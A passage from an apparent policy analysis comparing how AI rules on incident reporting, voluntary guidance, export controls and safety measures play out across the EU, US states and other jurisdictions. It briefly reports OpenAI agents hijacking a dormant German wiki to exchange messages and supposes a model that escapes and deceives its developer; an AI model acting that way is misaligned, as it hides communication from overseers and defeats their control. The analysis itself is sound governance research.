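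One case can show that a yes-or-no code for "incident reporting" is a poor guide to what happens after an incident, but not how often this is true. The case also doesn't test whether identical texts produce similar practice, because the EU and California define a reportable incident differently, and a careful reader would have expected different results. OpenAI may have told the Commission for reasons other than the legal duty, such as the enforcement powers that were about to take effect.

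OpenAI's other incidents are closer to a test of how one text is applied, because the same company dealt with the same regulator under the same article. OpenAI filed a formal report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI was also in contact with the AI Office about the RubyGems incident, but had filed no formal report on it when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared. The incidents may have differed in severity, and Euractiv notes that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

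A better test begins in January 2027, when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect. Both define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. If another model escapes and deceives its developer, three state governments will have to interpret the same clause.

### Voluntary rules that companies obey

Formally voluntary guidance can have much the same effect as law. The experts Schwab and colleagues consulted describe it as effectively compulsory in Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and say it changed companies' behaviour in Chile. If they are right, the survey's counts of binding provisions overstate how far practice in these countries differs from practice in the EU.

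The evidence, though, consists of a few experts' impressions, and an expert who says that companies obey may be thinking mainly of large domestic ones. A foreign developer with no office in the country might respond differently. Researchers could test the claim by comparing what companies did before and after a ministry issued its guidance.

A stronger example is the United States' Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The example is stronger because the order explicitly does not create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

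Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the IAPP, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

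The term "licensing" describes the effect of US practice better than its procedure. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually find out the criteria in advance and appeal a refusal, while a directive aimed at one company gives others much less information about what is required. Still, a developer planning a release would be unwise to treat the government's approval as optional. A coder would be right to record the June order as voluntary, but a study based on that code would place the US among the countries with no check before release.

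### The same EU law in 27 countries

The EU offers a cleaner comparison because the AI Act has the same legal force in every member state. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the act. He concludes that enforcement is now a greater test of the EU's single market than differences between national rules.

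There is little AI enforcement to compare so far. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, which removes national differences for the largest developers. National authorities are responsible for much of the rest, but the main rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline, so the national systems also started at different times.

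The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has a longer record because it has applied since 2018. National authorities enforce it, and Ireland's leads many of the largest cases because American technology companies have their European headquarters there. In a case about what WhatsApp told its users, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Other national authorities, working from the same law and the same facts, objected, and the board that settles such disputes told Ireland to reconsider. The final fine, in 2021, was €225 million, at least four and a half times the original proposal.

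Resources explain some of the differences in enforcement. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said they lacked the people and money to do everything the law requires, and that handling complaints left them little time for investigations of their own. In 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation on how authorities should handle cross-border cases, which suggests that a common text had not been enough to make their practice consistent.

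The WhatsApp case also shows that institutions can make practice consistent again, since the European Data Protection Board settled the dispute with one decision for the whole EU. Countries outside the EU that copy the AI Act will have no such board.

Researchers who compare enforcement need to know how many companies each regulator inspected, as well as how many it fined. Suppose one country's regulator inspects 200 companies and fines 10, while another's inspects 20 and fines 4. The first has imposed more fines, but the second has fined 20% of the companies it inspected, compared with 5% for the first. Even these rates could mislead if the second regulator inspects only companies it already suspects.

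### Whether companies will apply the strictest rule everywhere

Companies could make practice converge without any government changing its law. If a developer builds its models to meet the strictest rules and sells the same models everywhere, people in countries with no AI law get the same protections. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing arguments about whether this will happen.

Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to divide by market than data protection rules were. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, for example by giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers only what their laws require. This costs little because the expensive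 part, the model, already exists. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself, but only if it specifies them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model as a whole. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum standard for the companies that sign it.

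Each argument seems right about some measures. The Hugging Face test shows that a developer can turn off a model's filters without retraining it, so developers could presumably also vary the filters by country. The table roughly classifies the measures.

| Measure | Can a company vary it by market? |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and public documents | Easily |
| Filters on requests and answers | Fairly easily, because they are separate from the model |
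| Refusals trained into the model | Only by maintaining more than one version |
| Safety tests before release | Possible, but the results are useful everywhere |
| Security for the model's weights | Hardly, if every market uses the same weights |

On this view, testing and security are the most likely to converge, and disclosure is the least likely. Tech Policy Press makes a related argument for the EU's influence. EU rules require developers to test their models and document the results in a form that regulators and other companies can use. Once a developer has produced that evidence, reusing it may be easier than creating something different for each country.

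Anthropic's response to the export-control directive shows that a company with little time may be unable to vary even access between groups of users. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because the company couldn't separate the two groups at short notice. Companies can also leave a market instead of complying. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

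A researcher could test the two arguments by comparing what one developer does in several markets before and after a new duty takes effect. If an EU rule leads the developer to run new tests on every model, practice has spread. If only its European documents change, Christoph is right about that rule.

### Shared terms and different procedures

Some scholars think that governments use the same words for quite different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official AI policy texts from the EU, the US and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They looked at which words tend to appear within 15 words of each other, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

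$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of 15-word windows that contain word $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The score is 0 if the words occur together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always occur together. If two words each appear in 10% of windows and together in 5%, the score is ln 5 / −ln 0.05, or 0.54.

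The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang also measured which terms were best connected to other well-connected terms. In the EU texts, these terms named procedures for certifying products, such as "conformity assessment". In the US texts they named areas of life such as education, employment and finance, and in the Chinese texts they concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three jurisdictions use the same vocabulary to govern different things, which they call "structural incommensurability".

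The texts can show at most that governments describe different procedures, not whether companies end up doing different things. Language and document type also affect the comparison. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so its neighbours would differ from those of the English word "safety" even if the policies were identical. The collections mix a European statute with an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and different kinds of document name different procedures.

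The Hugging Face incident fits part of the argument. The EU and California both impose a duty to report AI incidents, but the same event led to a briefing in Brussels and no mandatory report in Sacramento. But the two systems don't seem "mutually unintelligible", as Guo and Zhang describe the major jurisdictions' rules. Regulators in both places understood well enough what had happened, and both demanded more information from the same company.
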